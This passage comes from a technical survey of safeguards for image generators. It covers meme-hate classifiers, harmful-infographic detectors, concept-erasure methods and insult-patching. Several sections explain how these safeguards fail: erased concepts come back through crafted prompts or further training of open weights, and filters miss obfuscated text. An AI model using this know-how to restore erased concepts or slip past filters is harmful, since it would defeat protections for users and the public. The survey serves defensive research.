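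Specially trained models have since closed most of the gap. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that scored 63.4 percent on Hateful Memes. They first taught it background facts that a program had looked up on Wikipedia, such as the history behind a reference to the Holocaust. They then trained it to classify memes, and finally trained it further on the ones it was least sure about. The resulting model scored 83.5 percent, compared with 80.4 percent without the background facts.

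Their experiments also give some evidence against having a model reason before it gives a verdict. The same model scored 72.0 percent when they trained it to write an explanation and then answer, compared with 75.6 percent when they trained it to answer directly. Learning to write explanations at the same time seems to have interfered with learning to classify.

General models do less well without special training. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) evaluated four leading models on a different test of 354 memes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 78.8 percent accuracy, while Kimi K2.6 was barely better than chance at separating harmful memes from harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but cost is also a problem because each model used many tokens even on this small test.

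High scores on a familiar dataset can also overstate a model's ability. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 500 basic memes and adapted each to ten groups, including Muslims, women, white people and disabled people. GPT-5-mini's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, was 73.6 on the Hateful Memes dataset and 50.2 on the new set. A Qwen model trained on Hateful Memes fell from 74.1 to 45.5, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to that dataset more than how to recognise insults.

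Unusual fonts and memes that condemned hatred were two of the most common causes of false alarms in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. An image generator with such a filter could block an anti-racism poster because the poster names the group it defends. The researchers raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 46.0 to 72.8 by adding a small learned adjustment to its internal signals. Learning the adjustment took only 500 memes, but these followed the same patterns as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of meme.

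Memes that only hint at something harmful are much harder to detect than openly offensive ones, and language adds to the difficulty. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 humorous images in English and Arabic for *Harm or Humor*. The table shows the share of harmful images that GPT-5.2 caught.

| Language | Openly harmful | Harmful by implication |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.5% | 49.7% |
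| Arabic | 47.4% | 42.0% |

In English jokes without pictures, the same model caught 87.9 percent of implied harm. These were different jokes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from combining text with a picture. The definition of harm also included themes that could merely cause discomfort, so some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found a more extreme weakness in a model trained mainly on Chinese, whose performance collapsed on memes from other cultures.

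### Infographics, records and app screens

An infographic can be dangerous without containing an insult or a disturbing picture. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for pictures whose harm lies in what someone could do with them. These pictures include diagrams that help with dangerous acts, false records, imitation app screens, notices that look official, and persuasive posters for harmful advice. Eleven image generators refused an average of 2.45 percent of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4 percent.

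The study then ran several detectors on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types.

| Detector | Harmful pictures caught |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% |
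| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, caught about three times as many images containing harmful text when it received the prompt along with the image, so an operator should give its output filter both.

The method in the last row has GPT-5.4 check three things for each of the five types of harm: whether the picture has the relevant content, whether that content would do substantial harm, and whether the visual presentation contributes to that harm. GPT-5.4 also looks for context that makes the picture harmless, such as a clear warning that a record is fake. The system flags the picture if all three conditions hold for at least one type of harm and there is no such context. This takes an average of 1.57 model calls per picture. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the same method raised the catch rate from 49.8 to 80.4 percent.

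Zhu and colleagues designed the method around the same five types of harm as the test, which probably helped its results. They report no false positives on 200 harmless pictures, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate that would matter in practice. A detector with a true rate of 1.5 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 200. If one picture in 1,000 were harmful, only about 6 percent of the pictures that detector flagged would be harmful.

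Better lettering makes single offensive words easier to catch, but it makes this kind of picture more harmful. Zhu and colleagues had AI judges rate how fully each picture achieved the harmful aim. Pictures with better text and data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.44, even when they came from the same generator and after adjusting for differences between prompts. Pictures with better layout also tended to be more useful for the harmful purpose. People who compared 100 pictures with written versions of the same material rated the pictures more helpful for every type of harm, especially false records and imitation screens.

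### OpenAI's biology and cyber tests

These ratings measure how useful a picture looks, not whether its instructions would work. The bioweapons expert, however, judged the accuracy of ChatGPT Images 2.0 infographics and found that some could help a novice. Because of that finding, OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the safety model that already checks the generator's inputs and outputs applies it. The company tested that model on 772 images from the risk category and found that its recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's systems for written answers. It didn't publish the rates or the number of harmless images in the set, so outsiders can't work out how many dangerous diagrams would get through. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for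 repeated misuse across conversations, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved.

OpenAI set cyber risks aside for Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't create and run code in a way that would let people scale up attacks. But people can copy code or instructions out of an image, so it made sense to test the next version for cyber risks directly.

In September 2026, OpenAI adapted its existing biology and cyber tests for language models to evaluate Images 2.5. It asked the generator to draw a picture showing its working and a final answer. Graders marked only the final answer, using the same criteria as for written answers. Neither of the two 2.5 models reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology or cyber.

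This method allows a direct comparison with chatbots. Unlike the expert's review of Images 2.0, it tests whether the model can produce a correct answer. It doesn't measure whether a clear diagram makes a dangerous procedure easier for a novice to follow. A model could also score poorly by drawing a correct answer badly. OpenAI kept the biology safeguards for Images 2.5 as a precaution.

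## Removing harmful visual content from the model itself

A filter that blocks pictures of wounds leaves the generator able to draw them, and people can run open-weight models without any filter. Some developers therefore try to change what the model can draw by removing pictures from the training data, steering each denoising step away from a concept, or editing the finished weights. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 GPU-hours, while some edits to an existing model take a few seconds.

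### Filtering the training data

OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data of GLIDE, an early diffusion model. Afterwards it could not get the model to draw people even in harmless pictures, and few customers would want a generator with that limitation.

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers used a narrower filter that removed explicit pictures from the training data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) measured the result with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter may have missed some explicit pictures, and it didn't cover the data on which the text encoder had already been trained. The versions also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole drop.

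Removing known CSAM from the training data is not enough to keep a model from producing it, because the model can combine concepts it learned from separate images. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore advise developers to remove all images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow this advice.

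Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering children out of training data works. They first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 percent of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures showing only adults. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6 percent it missed would amount to millions of images of children. Checking two billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector, though a company could run many copies in parallel.

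The researchers then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. People judged the resulting pictures. Filtering gave limited protection for closed models. It made the stand-in slightly harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. It gave no protection for open-weight models, because further training can restore a missing concept even if the filter was perfect.

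Filtering also changed harmless images. The filtered models were worse at drawing a playground when prompted for one, which would affect users such as toy shops and primary schools. Prompts for "woman" or "mother" were also less likely to produce young women.

Nudity may combine with the concept of a child differently than glasses do. The models were also small by commercial standards. But Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to weaken the protection, since more pictures of children would get past the same detector. They didn't test removing sexual content while keeping non-sexual pictures of children. That would restrict ordinary users less, but "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define than "a person under 18", so a detector for it would probably make more mistakes.

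### Steering away during generation

One argument against removing all harmful pictures from the training data is that a model can't recognise and avoid gore if it has never learned what gore looks like. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, advised against complete filtering because their method uses what the model has learned about unwanted content to steer away from it.

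The method extends a technique that diffusion models already use to follow prompts, called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise in the latent z twice, once with the prompt p and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε(z) + s[ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

A larger guidance scale s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate, using a text S that lists unwanted content such as "hate, harassment, violence", and subtracts a safety term γ:

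ε(z) + s[ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ[ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The factor μ restricts the correction to the parts of the latent where the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content. The program works it out separately for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S |ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)|) if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here λ is a threshold and s_S sets the strength of the correction. The published formula uses max instead of min, but the paper's text describes a cap at 1, which requires min.

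Suppose that for one number in the latent, the estimate is 0.1 with no prompt, 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.5 with the unsafe text. With s at 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6. The correction applies because the prompt's estimate is below the unsafe one. If s_S is large, μ reaches 1 and γ is 0.4, so the result becomes 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −1.4 and the step moves in the opposite direction. At another position, the unsafe estimate might be 0.05 and the other two the same. The prompt's estimate is well above the unsafe one there, so μ is 0 and the result stays at 1.6.

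Except in the strongest of the four settings, the model runs the first 7 to 15 steps without the safety term so that the picture's composition can form. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. The weakest setting removes a splatter of blood but may leave nudity in an oil painting. When a request would have produced nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something closer to a dress.

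To test this, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users. The set is called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), and the nudity comparison above also used it. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contain offensive language, yet 39 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them were inappropriate. That share fell to 19 percent with the medium setting, 13 percent with the strong one and 9 percent with the strongest. The classifier that judged the images wrongly flags about 9 percent of harmless ones, so many of the images it flagged at the strongest setting may have been acceptable.

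The method also reduced a bias in the model. The prompt "Japanese body" produced explicit nudity more than 75 percent of the time, compared with an average of 35 percent across 50 countries. With the strong setting, the rate for "Japanese body" fell to 12 percent and the average fell to about 9 percent.

The effect on quality depends on the measure. People rated the steered pictures as equal or better in more than 60 percent of comparisons. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting.

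Steering needs three estimates per step instead of the two needed for ordinary guidance, so it adds up to 50% more computation. It also doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight copy can choose whether to use it. Steering the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 resulted in even less nudity than steering version 1.4, so a developer who doubts that filtering or steering alone is enough can use both.

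### Training a concept out of the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues moved the subtraction from generation into training. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. It uses two copies of the model. One copy, with weights θ*, stays frozen. The other, with weights θ, learns to give the following answer when the prompt is the unwanted concept c:

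ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

x_t is a half-finished picture at step t. The bracket contains the difference that the concept's name makes to the frozen model's estimate, and η sets how strongly the new model should go the other way. If the frozen model estimates 0.1 without a prompt and 0.5 for "nudity", and η is 1, the new model's target is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. After 1,000 rounds of training, the word steers the picture away from nudity without any extra term during generation.

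How widely a concept is removed depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it mainly affects images whose prompts name the concept. It suits removing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more widely. It suits removing nudity, because many prompts that produce nudity don't mention it. On I2P, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data.

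A stronger setting removes more nudity and does more damage to pictures of ordinary objects such as golf balls and parachutes:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the damage almost five times as large. For most products, the reduction in nudity would not justify the added damage.

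Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to identify what the model drew. Recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the other objects the most. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings, so the classifier still recognised a church 54 percent of the time. Erasing "gore" might similarly remove the blood but leave the wounds.

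### Calculating the new weights directly

Training isn't always necessary. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights with a formula, in less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values. Call one such matrix W_old. The developer makes a list E of concepts to change, each with a new target output v*, and a list P of concepts to preserve. The best new matrix W minimises

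Σ_E ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum is small when the concepts in E produce their new targets, and the second when the concepts in P produce what they did before. The minimum has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

For nudity, the target is the model's output for an empty prompt. For an artist's style, the target can be the output for a general word such as "art".

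Two dimensions are enough to show how the formula works and what can go wrong. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which returns every concept unchanged. The developer wants to send the concept (1, 0) to zero and keep (1, 1) as it is. With a target of zero, the first sum in the left-hand bracket disappears, and the calculation is

W = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] × [[2, 1], [1, 1]]⁻¹ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] × [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] = [[0, 1], [0, 1]]

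The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 1), as the developer asked. Suppose the model also has a concept at (0, 1), which is on neither list. The matrix sends it to (1, 1), so the model treats it as the preserved concept. If (1, 0) were "nudity", (1, 1) "swimmer" and (0, 1) "diver in a wetsuit", a request for the diver would produce a swimmer.

This is unavoidable because matrix multiplication is linear. The unlisted concept, (0, 1), equals the preserved concept, (1, 1), minus the erased one, (1, 0). Since the matrix maps (1, 1) to itself and (1, 0) to zero, it must map (0, 1) to (1, 1).

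Adding the third concept to the list of things to preserve doesn't solve the problem either. The three demands now contradict each other, and the formula finds a compromise:

W = [[1/3, 1/3], [0, 1]]

The erased concept comes back as (1/3, 0), a third of its old strength, and the two preserved concepts move to (2/3, 1) and (1/3, 1), so all three are now slightly wrong. Real embeddings have much more room, with hundreds of dimensions, but related concepts still overlap. According to *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), erasing "nudity" makes pictures of "woman" and "person" worse.

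Gandikota and colleagues report much better results than the example. With nothing on the list of things to preserve, UCE cut recognition of an erased object from 78.2 to 2.6 percent, while recognition of other objects rose slightly, to 79.8 percent. However, the ten objects they tested were very different from one another, such as a French horn and a garbage truck, so erasing one was less likely to affect the others.

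The method also damages image quality when it erases too many concepts. Erasing 100 artists' styles while preserving 900 others barely changed general image quality, with FID rising from 14.5 to 15.1. Erasing 500 styles worsened FID to 72.4. A moderation list of hateful symbols or people to protect could easily exceed 500 entries.

UCE reduced nude images generated from the I2P prompts by 49 percent, less than the 64 percent for ESD-u. The ESD paper had reported 83 percent for ESD-u on the same prompts, so it is safer to compare methods using results from a single paper.

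Later work has changed parts of the formula. If the lists are short, the matrix that the formula inverts may have no inverse, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses an objective with an extra term that guarantees one. It also makes the edited matrix sparse, so most of its entries are zero. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) bases the edit on signals inside the network during denoising instead of on the encoded prompt. Those signals depend on the picture as well as the words, so they may capture forms of a concept that its name alone does not.

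### Switching off individual features

With ESD and UCE, the developer has little idea what else has changed. A sparse autoencoder offers a more readable way to edit a model. It is a small additional network that rewrites the generator's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of those features match something a person can name, such as butterflies or a brick texture.

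In *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), the autoencoder takes a vector x of 1,280 numbers from one position in the half-finished picture and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The training signals come from all 50 denoising steps, because a butterfly looks very different in a noisy latent than in a nearly finished one.

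Cywiński and Deja find the features for a concept by comparing pictures that contain it with pictures that don't. A feature's score is its share of all feature activity in the first group minus its share in the second. If a feature accounts for 8 percent of the activity in pictures of butterflies and 0.5 percent in the other pictures, its score is 0.075. Most features score close to zero, and about two features per object were enough to identify the object in most steps.

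During generation, the program passes the signal through the autoencoder and checks the selected features. Where one is more active than usual, the program multiplies it by a negative number, so the signal that continues through the network points away from the concept. The other features are unchanged. Before deciding to block a feature, a developer can display where it is active on the picture and see, for example, whether a "blood" feature also responds to ketchup.

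UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 art styles and 20 objects, measures how well a method erases a style or object and how much it damages the others. The first three columns below are for erasing a style, and the last three are for erasing an object. "Kept" means that a classifier still recognises the other styles or objects.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
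|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

UCE did far more damage on this benchmark than in its own paper. The benchmark uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on these styles and objects, which may make them harder to separate. SAeUron was clearly the best at erasing styles. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept, did better overall on objects.

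The benchmark contains nothing harmful, so it doesn't measure how well SAeUron would remove violence. The method was also less accurate on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, and it slows generation by about 10 percent. But one autoencoder can block several concepts at once, and after erasing six styles in turn, SAeUron preserved other content much better than competing methods.

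Later methods try to match features to concepts more cleanly. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with concept labels. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that pushes the patterns of different concepts apart, so that blocking one concept is less likely to affect another.

### Newer generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old. UCE's formula requires a fixed prompt encoding, which doesn't fit the joint attention used in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, another family of downloadable models. ESD's training target requires a noise estimate, but these models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction from noise to picture).

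Researchers disagree about how serious the second obstacle is. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with flow matching and omits it from the comparison on Flux. But a developer can replace the noise estimates in the ESD target with velocities, as an earlier method, EraseAnything, did. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything alternates between erasing the concept, partly by suppressing the image's attention to the concept's name, and preserving a separate set of concepts. It stores the change in a small add-on to the weights. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends the approach to video.

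The double-projection method avoids the attention layers. On Flux, it takes a few seconds to calculate new weights for the layers that first receive the prompt's embedding. When it erased "cassette player", the other nine objects in the test changed very little.

Autoregressive generators are further from the models these methods were built for. They build an image as a growing sequence of tokens, often thousands, so there is no noisy whole picture to steer. *Obliviate* (2026) points out that neither diffusion methods nor methods for language models carry over easily, since the order of the tokens also determines where things are in the picture. *EAR* (2025) adapts ESD's idea to the Janus-Pro model by training it to produce the image tokens of a substitute concept. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) does something similar for generators that build a picture from coarse to fine, and uses additional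 image tokens to keep small errors from accumulating.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method that works on both diffusion and autoregressive generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and the autoregressive model Infinity all have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the network that generates the image. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. The developer finds the transcoder features that respond to the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh" in a prompt for a cat in his style, and redirects them.

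Training the transcoder requires only prompts and the layer's responses to them, whereas SAeUron has to run the whole generator many times to collect its training signals. On the 12-billion-parameter Flux model, BLOCK removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the other methods and kept more of the remaining content. It also remained more effective than weight edits when the researchers removed several concepts one after another. As with SAeUron, the main tests used styles and objects from UnlearnCanvas.

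BLOCK acts on the prompt's signal, so it presumably works best when the prompt mentions the concept. Nudity and gore often appear in images generated from I2P prompts that don't mention them, which is why ESD-u changes layers beyond those where the prompt enters the model.

### Whether the concept is gone

In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later helped test that claim in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes two effects an edit can have. The edit can redirect the model, so that the word "church" no longer leads to a church although the model could still draw one, or it can make the model unlikely to draw a church whatever the prompt. In both cases the model draws a plausible picture of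 something else, so its response to "church" doesn't show which has happened.

Researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then used several independent tests to look for traces of the erased concepts. After erasure with UCE, the model drew the erased concept in 4.4 percent of images when prompted for it directly, but in 71.2 percent of images in the test that recovered it most often. For ESD-u, the figures were 1.0 and 31.8 percent.

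Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on pictures of the concept, left much less to find, with 0.6 percent in both cases. It also did much more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52.2 percent of the pictures, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. Some methods passed one test but failed another, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several tests.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept are another clue. As gradient ascent got stronger, the model increasingly produced one consistent replacement, probably the nearest thing it could still draw. After ESD, the replacements varied widely, as they would if the word had lost its meaning. A developer can check which pattern a model shows by prompting it for a few dozen pictures of the erased concept and seeing whether they resemble each other.

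Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that erased concepts were recoverable in Flux-type models too.

Developers of newer methods mostly accept this criticism of the older ones but argue that their own are different. Cywiński and Deja say that fine-tuning often masks a concept rather than removing it. In their test with prompts designed to bring erased concepts back, their method, SAeUron, lost little accuracy, while its rivals' accuracy dropped sharply. This is good evidence about what users can do through prompts, but it isn't evidence that the concept is gone, because SAeUron leaves all of the generator's weights unchanged.

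In BLOCK, Kumar and colleagues argue that anyone can restore the original model by removing SAeUron's autoencoder. They call their own edit persistent because their transcoder replaces a layer that the generator needs to run. But most of the network keeps its original weights, including the parts that turn the prompt's signal into a picture, so a persistent edit doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. The unedited versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also already public, and an edit can protect an open-weight model only if the developer makes it before release.

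Most of these methods suppress a concept rather than erase it. The difference matters less on a hosted model, because users can reach the generator only through prompts and uploads, and the provider can watch for repeated attempts to get around the suppression. A developer who plans to publish the weights should assume that somebody will be able to restore the concept.

The 13 concepts in Lu and colleagues' study were harmless objects, such as parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of three artists. Violence is more a relation between people than a thing with a particular look, and the researchers left such concepts for later work. It is also unclear how much related content an erasure should remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and a developer who erases nudity has to decide whether images of swimmers, statues and breastfeeding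 should go too.

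## Changing how the model writes text

Concept erasure works on things that have a typical look, such as blood or a church, but a slur on a sign has no typical look because it uses the same letters as harmless words. Staniszewski and colleagues observe that diffusion models tend to copy the requested wording into the picture, even when careful data filtering keeps the rest of the image harmless. A developer can interrupt this copying in the attention layers that carry the words into the picture, or in the text encoder that supplies those layers.

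### Finding the layers that choose the words

Earlier researchers looked for the layers responsible for a concept by giving one cross-attention layer the encoding of a different prompt and seeing what changed. This works only with ordinary cross-attention. In joint attention, the encoding changes from layer to layer, so a new prompt's initial encoding would be the wrong kind of input for a layer partway through the network.

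Staniszewski and colleagues avoided this problem with activation patching, which replaces internal signals in one run of a model with those from another run. Suppose the source prompt is "a sign that says OPEN" and the target prompt is "a sign that says LUNCH". To test one layer, they

1. generate a picture from the target prompt and store that layer's text keys and values,
2. generate a picture from the source prompt, but overwrite the layer's text keys and values with the stored ones,
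3. read the sign with OCR and score how well it matches LUNCH.

They repeat this for every layer over many pairs of prompts. They keep the layer with the highest average score and any others that score within a chosen margin of it.

In joint attention, the patched layer computes

softmax(Q[K_img; K\*_txt]ᵀ/√d)[V_img; V\*_txt]

The semicolons stack the rows for the image on top of the rows for the text, and the stars mark what comes from the target run. The image's own keys and values don't change. At this layer, a patch of the signboard that would have collected the value for OPEN instead collects the value for LUNCH, while all the other layers still use the source prompt.

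The search covered three generators: SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion; DeepFloyd IF, which uses the T5 text encoder; and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3).

| Model | Layers that choose the words | Attention layers searched | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 (numbers 55 to 57) | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 (number 17) | 22 | 0.21% |
| SD3 | 1 (number 10) | 24 | 0.23% |

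In a further test on SDXL, the text in the pictures matched the target word with a character F1 score of 0.19 even without patching, because unrelated words share some letters. Patching one of these layers raised the score to 0.20, two to 0.30 and all three to 0.32. Patching all 70 layers in the model raised it only to 0.34, so the three layers gave nearly nine tenths of that improvement. Patching only three layers also changed the pictures less. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.90 between the patched pictures and the originals with three layers and 0.72 with all 70.

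The layers respond to little besides the wording. When the target prompt changed both the word and the scene, for example from a sign to a book cover, the picture took the new word and kept the old scene. Staniszewski and colleagues found independent support when they trained a small add-on for SDXL's three layers, which improved the model's spelling. The same training on other groups of three layers worked much less well, and for some groups it made the spelling worse than the original model's.

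The low percentages cover only the choice of words. The text encoder still supplies the spelling, and the rest of the network draws the letters. Style is much more spread out across the layers. To turn the lettering on a sign in an SD3 image into graffiti or neon, the researchers had to patch at least 7 of the 24 layers, which also changed the background.

Leaving the first few denoising steps unpatched can help, because those steps set the layout of the picture. *TextGuider* (2025), which presents a method for improving lettering, reports that when a generator writes successfully, strong attention to the quoted words appears in the right place during the early steps. For SD3, leaving the first two of 28 steps unpatched slightly improved the results on complex prompts, but on simple signs the match with the target word fell from 0.68 to 0.53.

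### Replacing an insult while the picture forms

The same technique can keep an insult out of an image. Suppose a user asks for a robot holding a sign that says "idiot". A language model finds the insult in the prompt and suggests a replacement, such as a milder word or a row of stars. The generator then uses the original prompt in every layer except those that control the text in the image, which receive keys and values from the revised prompt.

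Staniszewski and colleagues tested this on 400 prompts, each containing a word from a public list of obscenities. They used OCR to extract the text from the finished pictures, then ran it through a toxicity classifier. They compared patching with three other methods. The simplest gives the revised prompt to the whole model. The second adds a negative prompt, which names something the picture should not contain, and the model steers away from it at each step. In this test, the negative prompt was the word "text" followed by the insult in quotation marks. The third, Safe Latent Diffusion, steers away from a fixed list of unwanted content.

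| Method | SD3: toxicity | SD3: SSIM | SDXL: toxicity | SDXL: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.018 | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| Revised prompt in all layers | 0.015 | 0.51 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| Negative prompt | 0.407 | 0.53 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.571 | 0.86 | 0.222 | 0.81 |

Patching removed almost as much toxic text as changing the whole prompt, and kept more of the original picture. If the toxicity score is a plain average, patching's score of 0.018 could mean that about seven of the 400 pictures contained an obvious insult and the rest contained none, compared with about six for the revised prompt. The toxicity scores for SDXL are lower throughout, probably because it spells so badly that OCR often finds no insult to score.

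Safe Latent Diffusion preserved the picture best because it changed very little, but it also left the insult largely unchanged. Adding profanity, slurs and insults to its list of unwanted content only reduced toxicity on SD3 from 0.571 to 0.568, probably because the list describes kinds of language, while the model only has to draw a particular string of letters on the sign. The negative prompt contained the exact word, but it still left a good deal of toxic text in SD3's pictures and changed their scenery almost as much as revising the whole prompt did.

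The classifier only received text that OCR could read, so it may have missed misspelled insults. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected model, so it is unclear whether Safe Latent Diffusion helped at all. The toxicity and text-matching scores reported for DeepFloyd IF are exactly the same as those for SD3, both for patching and for the revised prompt. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so the DeepFloyd IF result adds little evidence.

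### What patching adds to a prompt filter

Patching only works after a prompt filter has found the offensive word and a substitute has been chosen, so it is subject to the filter's mistakes. If the filter doesn't recognise a slur, the generator draws it. Phrases such as "yellow fever", which are offensive only in certain pictures, would also get through. When a chatbot expands a request before drawing it, the filter has to check the expanded version.

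Once a filter has found the insult, the operator could rewrite the prompt for the whole model instead of patching. Rewriting is easier and works on closed generators that outsiders reach through an API, but patching preserves the rest of the picture.

Staniszewski and colleagues argue that this matters even if the user has never seen the original picture, because people swear to express emotions, and the picture should express them too. They asked SD3 for a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with one of seven offensive messages, and generated ten pictures per message. Software rated his expression. When the whole model received a polite version of the message, he looked less angry and more neutral. With patching, he didn't become more neutral, although in some pictures the anger shifted towards fear.

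This is a small experiment, and an operator may reasonably decide that a calmer face is an acceptable side effect of a simpler system. Preserving the picture matters more when the user has already approved a design and wants ten versions of it with different slogans. It would also help with the curator's poster of the segregated dance hall, where the system could replace the slur with stars and keep the period style described in the rest of the prompt.

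Patching does not remove all of the message's influence. The man in the experiment stays angry because the other 23 layers still receive the offensive message. If the message were a racial slur, the remaining influence could affect how the model draws the people around the sign. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this kind of influence in FLUX.2 from 97.5 to 65.0 percent of test cases by masking part of the prompt's signal in the early steps. An output filter should therefore check the whole picture even after patching has cleaned up the sign.

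Staniszewski and colleagues say the protection requires no extra computation. This is nearly true with ordinary cross-attention, because the substitute keys and values need only one more run of the text encoder. In SD3, however, earlier layers process the text together with the partly generated image before it reaches layer 10, so the system presumably has to run those layers on the revised prompt too, at every step.

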